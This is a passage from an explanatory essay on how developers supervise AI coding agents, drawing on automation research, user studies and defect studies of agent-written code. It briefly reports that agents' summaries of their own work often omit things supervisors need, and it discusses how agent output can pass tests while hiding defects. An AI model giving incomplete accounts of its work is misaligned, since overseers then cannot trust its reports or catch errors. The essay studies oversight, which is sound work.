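Agents seldom mention problems outside their task, so catching those problems falls largely to the person directing the agents. That person will question the 5-second timeout only if they know enough about the payment system to find it odd, and reading agents' work all day may not teach them enough. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a long-running study in which 82% of professional developers spent less time writing code, and their work shifted towards checking it. Pilots and chemical plant operators went through a similar change decades ago.

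### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about plants where computers had taken over the controls and operators stayed on to supervise. She argued that more may depend on the operator as automation becomes more advanced.

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. These tasks usually include checking that the system works and taking over when it doesn't.

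Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who once made smooth adjustments may overshoot after months of only watching, and then can't tell whether the plant or their own correction is causing odd readings. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack those skills.

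Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this.

In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

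If Bainbridge is right, better automation can make supervisors worse, because rare failures give them little practice and little reason to pay attention. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

### What carries over to software

Bainbridge thought that people could solve problems impressively when they had enough time, and that a process was much easier to supervise if it could be shut down simply and cheaply. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air to think, but a developer can usually pause a coding agent, spend an hour reading the code and go back to yesterday's version. Supervising an agent also doesn't require fine manual skills that could decline without practice.

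The half-hour limit on vigilance also applies less directly, because it concerns displays on which little happens, while developers who supervise agents often have too much to read. Permission requests are more like those displays, since a developer may review dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

But developers can't undo everything. An agent can delete a database that has no backup. Restoring the 30-second limit takes a minute, but by then the company has charged some customers twice. An engineer called out at night to fix the payment system is also under time pressure, like Bainbridge's operators, and may be reading the code for the first time.

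More importantly, nobody reverses a change until they suspect it is wrong. The 5-second limit would work well until the end of the month, and by then the developer may have approved hundreds of other changes. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Code that retries every failed request can likewise make a failing service look healthy.

Her points about leftover tasks and fading knowledge are the ones that apply best to software development. Developers still have to handle unclear requirements and the strange failures that agents couldn't fix, and they need to understand the system to deal with either. AI reviewers can take over some of the checking, since they find many bugs that people miss, but they lack information that only the developer or a colleague has.

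### The picture an author builds

Someone who writes payment code by hand has to decide what happens when a bank doesn't reply. They read the surrounding code, learn that it resends the payment, and perhaps spend an afternoon finding out why a test produced two confirmations for one payment. By the end, they know roughly how the system works, including how long a confirmation normally takes and what happens if it is late.

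*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) uses the term "project comprehension" for a developer's working understanding of how and why a system operates. Developers can lose some of this understanding when they accept an agent's changes without working out how those changes fit into the rest of the code. Storey, whom *Vibe-GUIDE* cites, calls the accumulated loss "cognitive debt".

People notice an anomaly only if they expected something else, and this picture gives an engineer those expectations. Freund needed a similar picture to suspect the busy login processes. If two confirmations appeared for one payment, an engineer who wrote the payment code would probably suspect the retry, while one who had only approved the code might assume the second was a duplicate log entry.

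Writing code by hand has only a limited effect of this kind. Bainbridge wrote that operators who ran a plant manually noticed abnormal readings on the instruments they used, but might be as poor as supervisors at noticing changes on the others. Developers likewise know their own part of a large system best. The developer who asked about the timeout at lunch hadn't written it and relied on a colleague's understanding. If agents write most of the code, fewer colleagues will have that understanding to share.

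### What developers check and skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. Much of their supervision came before the agent wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with one of four shortcuts:

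- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming summaries, function names or lists of files for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know

None of the four would catch the 5-second timeout. The last would miss it because a developer who knows little about banks has no reason to doubt the agent.

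The developers took more care when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that other teams depended on, while another let agents work freely on demonstrations. But careful reading has limits. A developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives an experienced developer using an agent in an unfamiliar language as an example of experts relying too much on AI.

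Even developers who review code carefully may be less careful about what the agent does while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

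People who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without reading the requests more often than others did. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and get more requests. Many of the approvals were probably harmless, and unread requests don't always mean nobody is supervising. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

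These studies describe habits, while *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supervisors catch errors. Thirty-six participants did Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the checks but had a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

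The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking an AI's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job, much as Bainbridge would expect. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The hidden defects are fairly similar to the shortened timeout. But every participant worked with an agent on every task, so the experiment can't show whether people miss more defects in an agent's code than in their own.

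### What delegation does to understanding

Coding agents can help people get much more done. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students did similar tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and with OpenHands, a coding agent. They completed 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent.

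Fifty-five percent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One explained that "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes". However, students finished some of the tasks only when they had the agent. On those tasks, it gave them working code that they only partly understood, where otherwise they would have had none.

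Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured understanding directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the excerpts shown in the questions.

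| What the question asked | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group did better and finished sooner on the first task. The large gap in recognising snippets is unsurprising, since people remember what they typed, and it is less of a concern because a supervisor can always look at the code again. The gap in explaining what a piece of code is for matters more, because the students could see the code when they answered.

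The two groups scored almost the same on the questions closest to the timeout problem, which asked what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved even though they didn't know the code. The first explanation is not very convincing, because both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

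Next, all the students had to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, because agent users started with better code but understood it less. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood their code better than those who accepted them automatically, but they also tended to know more about web programming to begin with. They still understood less than the average chatbot user.

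The quality of finished work also became a poor guide to how well its author understood it. Using the agent, students with weak web programming skills submitted first versions about as accurate as strong students' versions, but understood their code less well. A manager who sees only the merged changes may not know who to ask when the payment system behaves strangely.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how developers learn something new, part of an Anthropic research programme. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.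 The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill supervisors particularly need. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average.

Errors probably explain part of the difference. The typical participant without AI ran into three and had to resolve them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use. In the three patterns where people left the writing or debugging to the assistant, average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the three where they asked about concepts or for explanations of the code, averages ranged from 65% to 86%. Each pattern had two to seven people. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able may have asked better questions.

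All three experiments used models that are now well out of date. Today's models make fewer errors, so supervisors have fewer to catch but also fewer to learn from. The experiments were also too short to show how years of supervising affect someone who already codes well. Pilots are a discouraging precedent, because their manual flying skills decayed despite extensive training, according to *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026).

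### The compiler comparison

Programmers have given up detailed understanding before. Most never read the instructions that a compiler produces from their code for the processor to run. Perhaps developers can likewise stop reading code and understand their systems through requirements, designs and observed behaviour. The students who could predict the effect of a change without knowing their code well offer some support for this. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought that if the tests captured everything the designers wanted, the code could become a "complete black box" that AI would rewrite whenever the requirements changed.

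Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because the programming language defines what their program means. The compiler makes many choices, such as where in the processor to keep a number, but these normally don't affect the result. If the program leaves out something essential, the compiler usually reports an error. Languages such as C leave the meaning of some programs undefined, which has caused bugs that surprised experienced programmers. In most cases, though, reading the program is enough to know what it will do.

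An instruction in English leaves much more open. A developer might ask an agent to stop the payment servers from running out of connections without saying whether to shorten the timeout or add connections, or what to do about a payment if the bank replies late. The agent infers the answers, which affect whether customers pay twice. A developer who reads only the request won't learn what the agent decided.

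Interviewees described this problem to Dhanorkar and colleagues. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T, where an agent might write a program for exactly that journey when the developer needed a setting for how long to stop. Another found that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then make a different one in another part hours later. Making agents give the same output every time would not solve the problem, because a consistent agent can still guess wrongly about late replies.

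Developers can narrow the gap by writing detailed specifications and better tests, or by having the agent list every decision that the request left open. Reading ten decisions is much quicker than reading a thousand lines of code, and a developer might well notice an entry such as "if the bank replies late, send the payment again". But an agent can list only the guesses it recognises as guesses, and agents' reports often omit things a supervisor would want to know.

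Supervising an agent is in some ways more like leading a team than using a compiler. A lead developer also gives loose instructions and doesn't read every line. This works partly because the person who wrote each part understands it and can answer questions about it later. If agents write every part, the lead may be the only person in a position to understand any of it.

### Agents that explain and teach

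Agents can also help people understand a system. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a developer describes using AI to grasp a project's context quickly instead of spending days on documents, code and knowledge-transfer sessions with colleagues. A newcomer who works this way may understand the project better, but colleagues will hear less about the newcomer's plans.

Whether people learn from AI seems to depend on what they ask for. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance made later unaided work worse, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Since participants chose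 what to ask for, motivation may explain some of these differences. But in the study by Balepur and colleagues, six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as those who pasted in the task description. The six may have asked for explanations because they were already confused.

Busy developers may not ask for explanations. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIELD, a prototype that offers explanations unprompted. The coding agent records each change along with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other agents check the change against a record of what the developer has shown they understand, looking for an idea the developer may not know. SHIELD then queues a question about that idea for the developer to answer at any time. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD gives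 a short lesson and later checks whether the developer has understood it.

Mehra and colleagues had not yet tested SHIELD in a user study, and developers with a deadline may leave the queue unanswered. SHIELD's lessons also start from the coding agent's account of its own reasoning, so they are likely to miss whatever that agent overlooked. After the timeout edit, SHIELD might explain that long waits tie up connections, which the developer already knew. It would be more useful to ask what happens to a payment if the bank replies after the program has stopped waiting. The developer could answer that from the code, and might then ask a colleague how often banks reply that late.

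## What defect studies of AI-written code show

If engineers who direct agents catch fewer errors informally, more defects may be reaching users. Since 2025, researchers have looked for signs of this in thousands of open-source projects. They have reached conflicting results, partly because they count different things.

### What a study has to count

To answer the question, a study has to count escaped defects. Many studies instead count warnings from programs that scan code for suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable. Warnings are easy to collect and some point to real bugs, but the 5-second timeout wouldn't trigger one.

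The study also needs to compare agents' changes with similar human work, because developers choose which tasks to give agents. If they hand over the simple ones, agents' changes will need few fixes even if the agents are careless. Agents will look worse than they are if developers give them the messiest parts of a neglected project.

Even a fair comparison of escaped defects wouldn't show whether the checks had become weaker, because more defects can also escape when the code contains more errors to begin with. Suppose people write 100 changes containing 20 errors and the checks catch 16, so four reach users. Then agents write 100 similar changes, and six errors reach users. The agents may have made 30 errors, with the checks still catching 80%, or they may have made 20, with the checks catching only 70%.

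To tell whether the checks became weaker, researchers need to know how many errors there were before the checks. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that existing measurements of AI-generated code can't include errors that somebody fixes before the code is committed. Even if the checks did become weaker, the cause could be rushed code review rather than missing conversations.

### Fixes in the month after a merge

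*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) comes closest to comparing escaped defects in agents' and people's work. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It compares 2,012 merged changes by agents with 4,063 by people, all in popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025.

For each change, the researchers looked for a later pull request that fixed an error the change had introduced. A candidate had to be labeled as a fix, edit at least one of the same files and be merged within 30 days. They then used a language model to classify whether each candidate fixed an error from that particular change. In the samples they checked, 90% of the fixes the model had accepted were genuine.

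In the full set of agents' changes, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but this last check confirmed one for only 4.5%. Counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

Overall, 3.68% of agents' changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of people's, a difference of about one extra fix for every 75 changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). At the overall rates, a team that switched from people to agents and merged twice as many changes would have about three times as many to fix.

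The study would probably have counted the shortened timeout, since the double payments would begin at the end of the month and somebody would change the 5 back to a 30. But a fix within a month doesn't always mean that a defect escaped, because developers sometimes correct an error before the next release. Agents' errors may also come to light sooner than people's. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes.

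The study also doesn't show whether agents wrote worse code or reviewers caught less of it. Agarwal and colleagues found that many of the changes agents merged at the time had received no human review, and people's changes might have needed just as many fixes if nobody had read them. Agents' changes that later needed a fix had, on average, spent slightly less time in review, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared changes within the same project. In that comparison, changes with more review activity were more likely to need a fix, presumably because reviewers have more to say about difficult changes.

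### Results that favour agents

Other studies have found that agents' changes do as well as people's, or better. Two of them counted reverts, in which developers undo a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) also used AIDev, but followed each merged change for 90 days. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for commits with traces of an agent, and compared them with human commits in the same projects.

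| Study | Agent | Agent's changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

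In Kraishan's data, only Codex's and Devin's rates differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security flaw and found them in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of people's, partly because people more often left passwords or keys in the code.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared how often merged changes introduced bugs in Python projects. They sampled 2,275 changes by agents and 2,275 by people, with equal numbers from each project in each period. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences weren't statistically significant. They also found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, which may have made the agents' results look better.

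Together, these results make it hard to argue that agents' code is generally much worse than people's, but they are weaker evidence that it is better. Kraishan counts a change as reverted if a later commit to the file it altered most has a message about reverting, so the count can include reversals of other changes. That may be why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. The comparison also mixes projects. The human changes come from 810 projects, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes come from other projects, where developers may revert less often.

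The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of agents. Kraishan found far fewer reverts for Codex than for Devin, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that Codex's changes needed a confirmed fix more often than Devin's (5.5% against 3.7%). Both studies used data from AIDev.

Khosravani and Mockus's second measure strongly favoured agents. For bugs that people had fixed, they checked who had last changed the same file before the fix. Claude Code had made that change only 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict, which suggests that its commits introduce few bugs.

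But the measure leaves out fixes by agents, and agents make most of the fixes to their own changes. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, people opened 27.4% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89.1% of the fixes to human changes. If the same split held here, an agent with as many bugs as people would score about 0.31, provided it wrote only a small share of the commits. Claude Code's score of 0.33 could therefore reflect who fixes the bugs rather than how many there are. The two studies cover different ways of using agents, so the split here may be different.

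All these comparisons also count some AI-written code as human-written. Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Unmarked AI code in the human group makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The evidence is also old for this field. The AIDev changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the other two studies compare data from November 2025 or earlier. The studies report results by product rather than by model, but the models behind those products are now at least a year old. Newer models probably make fewer errors per change, but people may be reading each change less closely.

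### Warnings and complexity

Comparing projects before and after they adopt an agent doesn't require identifying which lines the agent wrote. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) did this for 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared how these projects changed over time with how 1,380 matched projects did, which had a similar recent history but no sign of Cursor, so that any trend affecting both groups would cancel out.

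After projects adopted Cursor, warnings were 30% higher than the comparison predicted, and complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, was 42% higher. The amount of new code rose several-fold in the first month, but this gain was gone after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Both effects were stronger in projects where Cursor users did most of the work, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

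Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. After adjusting for the growth of each codebase, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. More complex code could weaken informal error catching, since an engineer who opens a file for another reason is less likely to spot something odd in code they can't follow. The study didn't test this, and it didn't count bugs or escaped defects. It also has no record of which models the developers chose, and some of the comparison projects may have used other AI tools.

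In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual flaws to see whether anyone removed them. They ran scanning tools on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, using data up to March 2026. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89% made the code harder to maintain, 6% could make the program fail and 5% concerned security.

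In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the issues remained. Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to remain as those less than three months old (22.8% and 21.3%), which suggests that issues not removed early tend to stay.

One of the worse cases was in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites. Devin added a line that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. This was a failure of formal checking, because an ordinary scanning tool detects this kind of error without anyone happening to notice it. The same is true of every issue in the study, so their survival is weak evidence about informal error catching.

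Liu and colleagues didn't compare the AI code with code written by people, which may be just as bad. The AI commits also cleaned up existing code, removing slightly more maintenance issues than they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

### Defects that the task didn't mention

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on errors that resemble the shortened timeout. One example comes from pytest, a testing tool for Python. A contributor changed pytest to recognise a virtual environment (a folder that keeps one project's packages separate from another's) by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed its tests and review, but conda, a popular package manager, didn't create that file, so pytest began collecting test files from installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days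 later, and a conda maintainer joined the urgent discussion that followed. The error might never have happened if the contributor had mentioned the plan to that maintainer beforehand.

One study used 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which one change introduced a defect and a later change fixed it. Agents received the original task without any hint of the defect, and hidden tests then checked whether they had completed the task and avoided the defect. Across eleven models, agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases on average, but did both in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of doing both, at 24.5%.

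When the researchers described the defect to the agents, the success rate rose to 91.2%. So the agents could usually have prevented these defects if they had identified them. Most of the defects were easy to fix once known. In 129 of the 212 cases, the program gave a wrong result without reporting an error, like the payment system that charges customers twice.

These numbers don't show that agents are worse than people at foreseeing problems, because the researchers chose only cases in which the original human change contained the defect. People would therefore score zero. On average, agents avoided the defect in about a quarter of the tasks they completed, so they avoided some errors that a human author and any reviewers had missed. They may also have introduced others that the hidden tests didn't cover. A fair comparison would add tasks in which the human author avoided an easy mistake,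 to see how often agents make it.

The hidden tests may also have failed some good solutions. According to OpenAI, tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because their authors wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution.

Instructions to think ahead raised some agents' scores (Claude Opus 5's rose by 11 percentage points), but they often made agents worse at the original task. Popular sets of code review instructions didn't raise the scores.

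Half of the defects in these cases took 88 days or more to fix, so a study that stops after 30 days, like the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, would miss most of them. If agents' defects take longer to surface than people's, a short study could even make the agents look better.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' code causes trouble later by having four agents build on code written by either agents or people. The agents completed fewer tasks when they built on agents' code, with drops of up to 13.1%. The clearest differences between the two kinds of code were subtle, such as how they checked inputs and handled errors. Deciding what a program should do when a bank doesn't reply is an example of error handling.

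This comes closer to isolating code quality, since the later tasks were the same. But if the human code came from merged changes, as it usually does in such benchmarks, reviewers may already have improved it, and their work could account for part of the difference.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether an agent has resolved a real issue. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

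The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the AI results for the maintainers' strictness. Even then, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

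The newest model METR studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, tests directly whether changes are good enough to merge. Cognition, its developer, has a commercial interest in the results because it also makes Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The criteria include test quality, code style and whether the agent kept to the task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes that version's grading, which combines hidden tests with a list of requirements written by a maintainer.

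In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model's release. Earlier versions of the benchmark used deliberately hard tasks. If 2.0 does too, the score probably understates how many everyday changes a maintainer would accept. The score also can't be compared with METR's figure to measure progress, because the tasks and grading differ.

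In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, which shows that they want things that tests don't check. Some of these are in a style guide, and others are habits that regular contributors learn from years of comments on their work. A company that merges every change that passes its tests gives up the check that maintainers provide.

A rejected change isn't necessarily defective. A function with a confusing name, for example, can still work correctly. The maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human changes their projects had once accepted, so some of their standards must be matters of taste or have changed over time. METR's categories also don't show how often a rejection came from someone informally catching an error.

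FrontierCode covers only the standards that a maintainer can put into words. In Shaw's terms, asking a maintainer to list requirements can bring out implicit context but may miss what is tacit. Such a list could still be very useful, because developers can give it to agents before the work starts. But a maintainer of the payment system might list rules about naming, testing and error messages without thinking of the slow bank, because no recent change had involved it.

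### Why single outages mislead

Large outages may have nothing to do with AI, though people often cite them as evidence about AI-written code. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted websites and apps around the world. Amazon attributed it to a hidden defect in the automation that manages the network addresses of one of its databases. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at the same time. One was running late and installed an outdated set of addresses, which the other then deleted in a routine clean-up. This left the database with no addresses, and engineers had to repair it by hand. The failure is weak evidence about coding agents because it came from conventional automation.

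Companies have also denied that AI was responsible for particular incidents. Microsoft said agents played no part in its November 2026 outage, and Amazon has disputed some reports about AI-assisted changes. Both companies have records that could settle these questions, but they also sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to play down any connection.

Even if an agent's change were confirmed to have caused an outage, that wouldn't show that agents cause more outages than people writing similar changes. That comparison requires a count of all the changes that went well, which news reports don't provide. Outages are also only the most dramatic defects, and a less visible one, such as a month of double payments, might never be reported.

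Industry figures don't rely on a single incident, but they often come from companies with something to sell. Faros AI, which sells analytics to software companies, linked AI use to more defects per developer. Its commercial interest doesn't make the finding wrong, but the association doesn't show that AI caused the extra defects.

### A study that could settle it

A large company could run a much better test. It would randomly assign each suitable task either to a developer working by hand or to one directing an agent, so that the agents didn't get all the easy work. It would save every version of the code, including those from before the first commit, and record which check found each error. It would then follow the changes for at least a year, since many defects take months to appear.

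Such a trial would need about 2,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found (2.34% against 3.68%). It would need more if developers in the same team tend to make similar mistakes, and more again to compare how well each check worked.

Measuring the informal part would be harder. The company could let developers work as usual and have observers note whom they talk to, as Ko and colleagues did at Microsoft, but being observed might change how often they talk. It couldn't simply require half the developers to discuss their plans with a colleague, because a required conversation is a formal check.

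Whenever a defect reached users, investigators would interview the team, as Aranda and Venolia did, and ask whether anyone had known the fact that would have prevented it. They would have to do this for both groups, because developers who write code by hand also fail to ask colleagues. The double payments would count as a missed chance to catch a defect informally only if a colleague had known about the slow bank, since otherwise no conversation within the company could have prevented them.

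## How several checks combine, with worked numbers

A company that loses its informal catches keeps its formal checks, which may find some of the same errors, so the damage depends on how much the two overlap. Nobody has measured this by comparing a real team with and without its informal catches, so the numbers in the two worked examples below are invented.

### Four checks that miss errors independently

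The simplest case assumes that checks miss errors independently. This means that an error which got past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then:

escaped defects = defects written × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the catch rates of the n checks.

Suppose a team writes code with 1,000 defects in it. Questions to colleagues catch 10% of the defects that reach them, noticing things in passing catches 15%, code review 40% and tests 60%. The number that escapes is:

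1,000 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 184

If agents take over the work and both informal checks disappear, 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 240 defects escape, or 31% more. To bring escapes back down to 184, review would have to catch about 54% of the defects instead of 40%, which a good AI reviewer might well manage. But if the agents also write three times as many defects because they write much more code, review would have to catch about 85%.

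In this example, tripling the number of defects does more damage than losing the conversations. Even with all four checks in place, 551 defects would get through.

Losing the two informal checks increases the number of escaped defects by 31% however good review and tests are, but the increase is only a few defects when review and tests catch nearly everything. If together they let through only 1% of 1,000 defects, about 10 would escape without the informal checks, compared with 8 with them.

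The order of the checks changes how many defects each one appears to catch, but not how many escape. Questions and noticing catch 235 defects between them if they come first, but only 56 if they come last. If these informal checks disappear, 56 more defects escape, because review and tests still catch the other 179.

### Checks that miss the same errors

We can't reasonably assume that checks miss defects independently in a case like the slow bank, which review and tests would both miss. Suppose instead that half the defects are visible in the code, like an undefined variable, and half can be found only with outside knowledge, like the 5-second timeout. Each formal check catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. An informal check catches none of the first kind and 40% of the second, or 20% overall. The table shows the share of defects that escape.

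| Checks | Defects that show in the code | Defects that need outside knowledge | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| Three formal | 0.1% | 72.9% | 36.5% |
| Two formal and one informal | 1% | 48.6% | 24.8% |

These two checks together let 41% of defects through, whereas two independent checks that each catch 50% would let 25% through. The first check removes most of the defects that show in the code, so nine in ten defects that reach the second check need outside knowledge to find. The second check catches only 18% of what reaches it, and a third such check would catch 11%. The informal check would catch about 40% of what reaches it, twice its average, because the defects left over are mostly the kind it is good at finding.

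The company would need five more formal checks to do better than the one informal check, but a manager who compared average catch rates would add the third formal check.

Better coding agents might not help much either. If they made no errors that show in the code, they would write half as many defects, but the number that escaped two formal checks would fall only from 410 per 1,000 to 405.

These results depend heavily on the informal check's 40% catch rate. If it caught only 10% of the defects that need outside knowledge, 37% of all defects would escape, and a third formal check would be slightly better. A low figure is quite possible, since hospital staff in the study by Kazemi and colleagues caught few of the prescribing errors that reached them.

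*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the general rule. Each check has some probability of missing each possible fault. The share of faults that two checks both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss probabilities, which is positive when they tend to miss the same faults. For the two formal checks above, this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.41.

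The covariance can be negative only if the checks are of different kinds. Repeating the same kind of check therefore never does better than independence predicts, and does worse unless every fault is equally hard to find. Adding the informal check, which is of a different kind, gives 0.41 × 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.248, which is better than the 0.328 that independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues use the everyday example of people trusting a colleague's check of their arithmetic more than their own second attempt.

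They also point out that counting faults can mislead, because some faults cause many more failures than others. A check that finds fifty harmless faults may be less useful than one that finds the fault causing the double payments.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

People had shared blind spots long before AI. Engineers of critical systems sometimes ask several teams to write the same program separately, then run all the versions at once and use the output that most of them produce. This works best if the versions fail independently.

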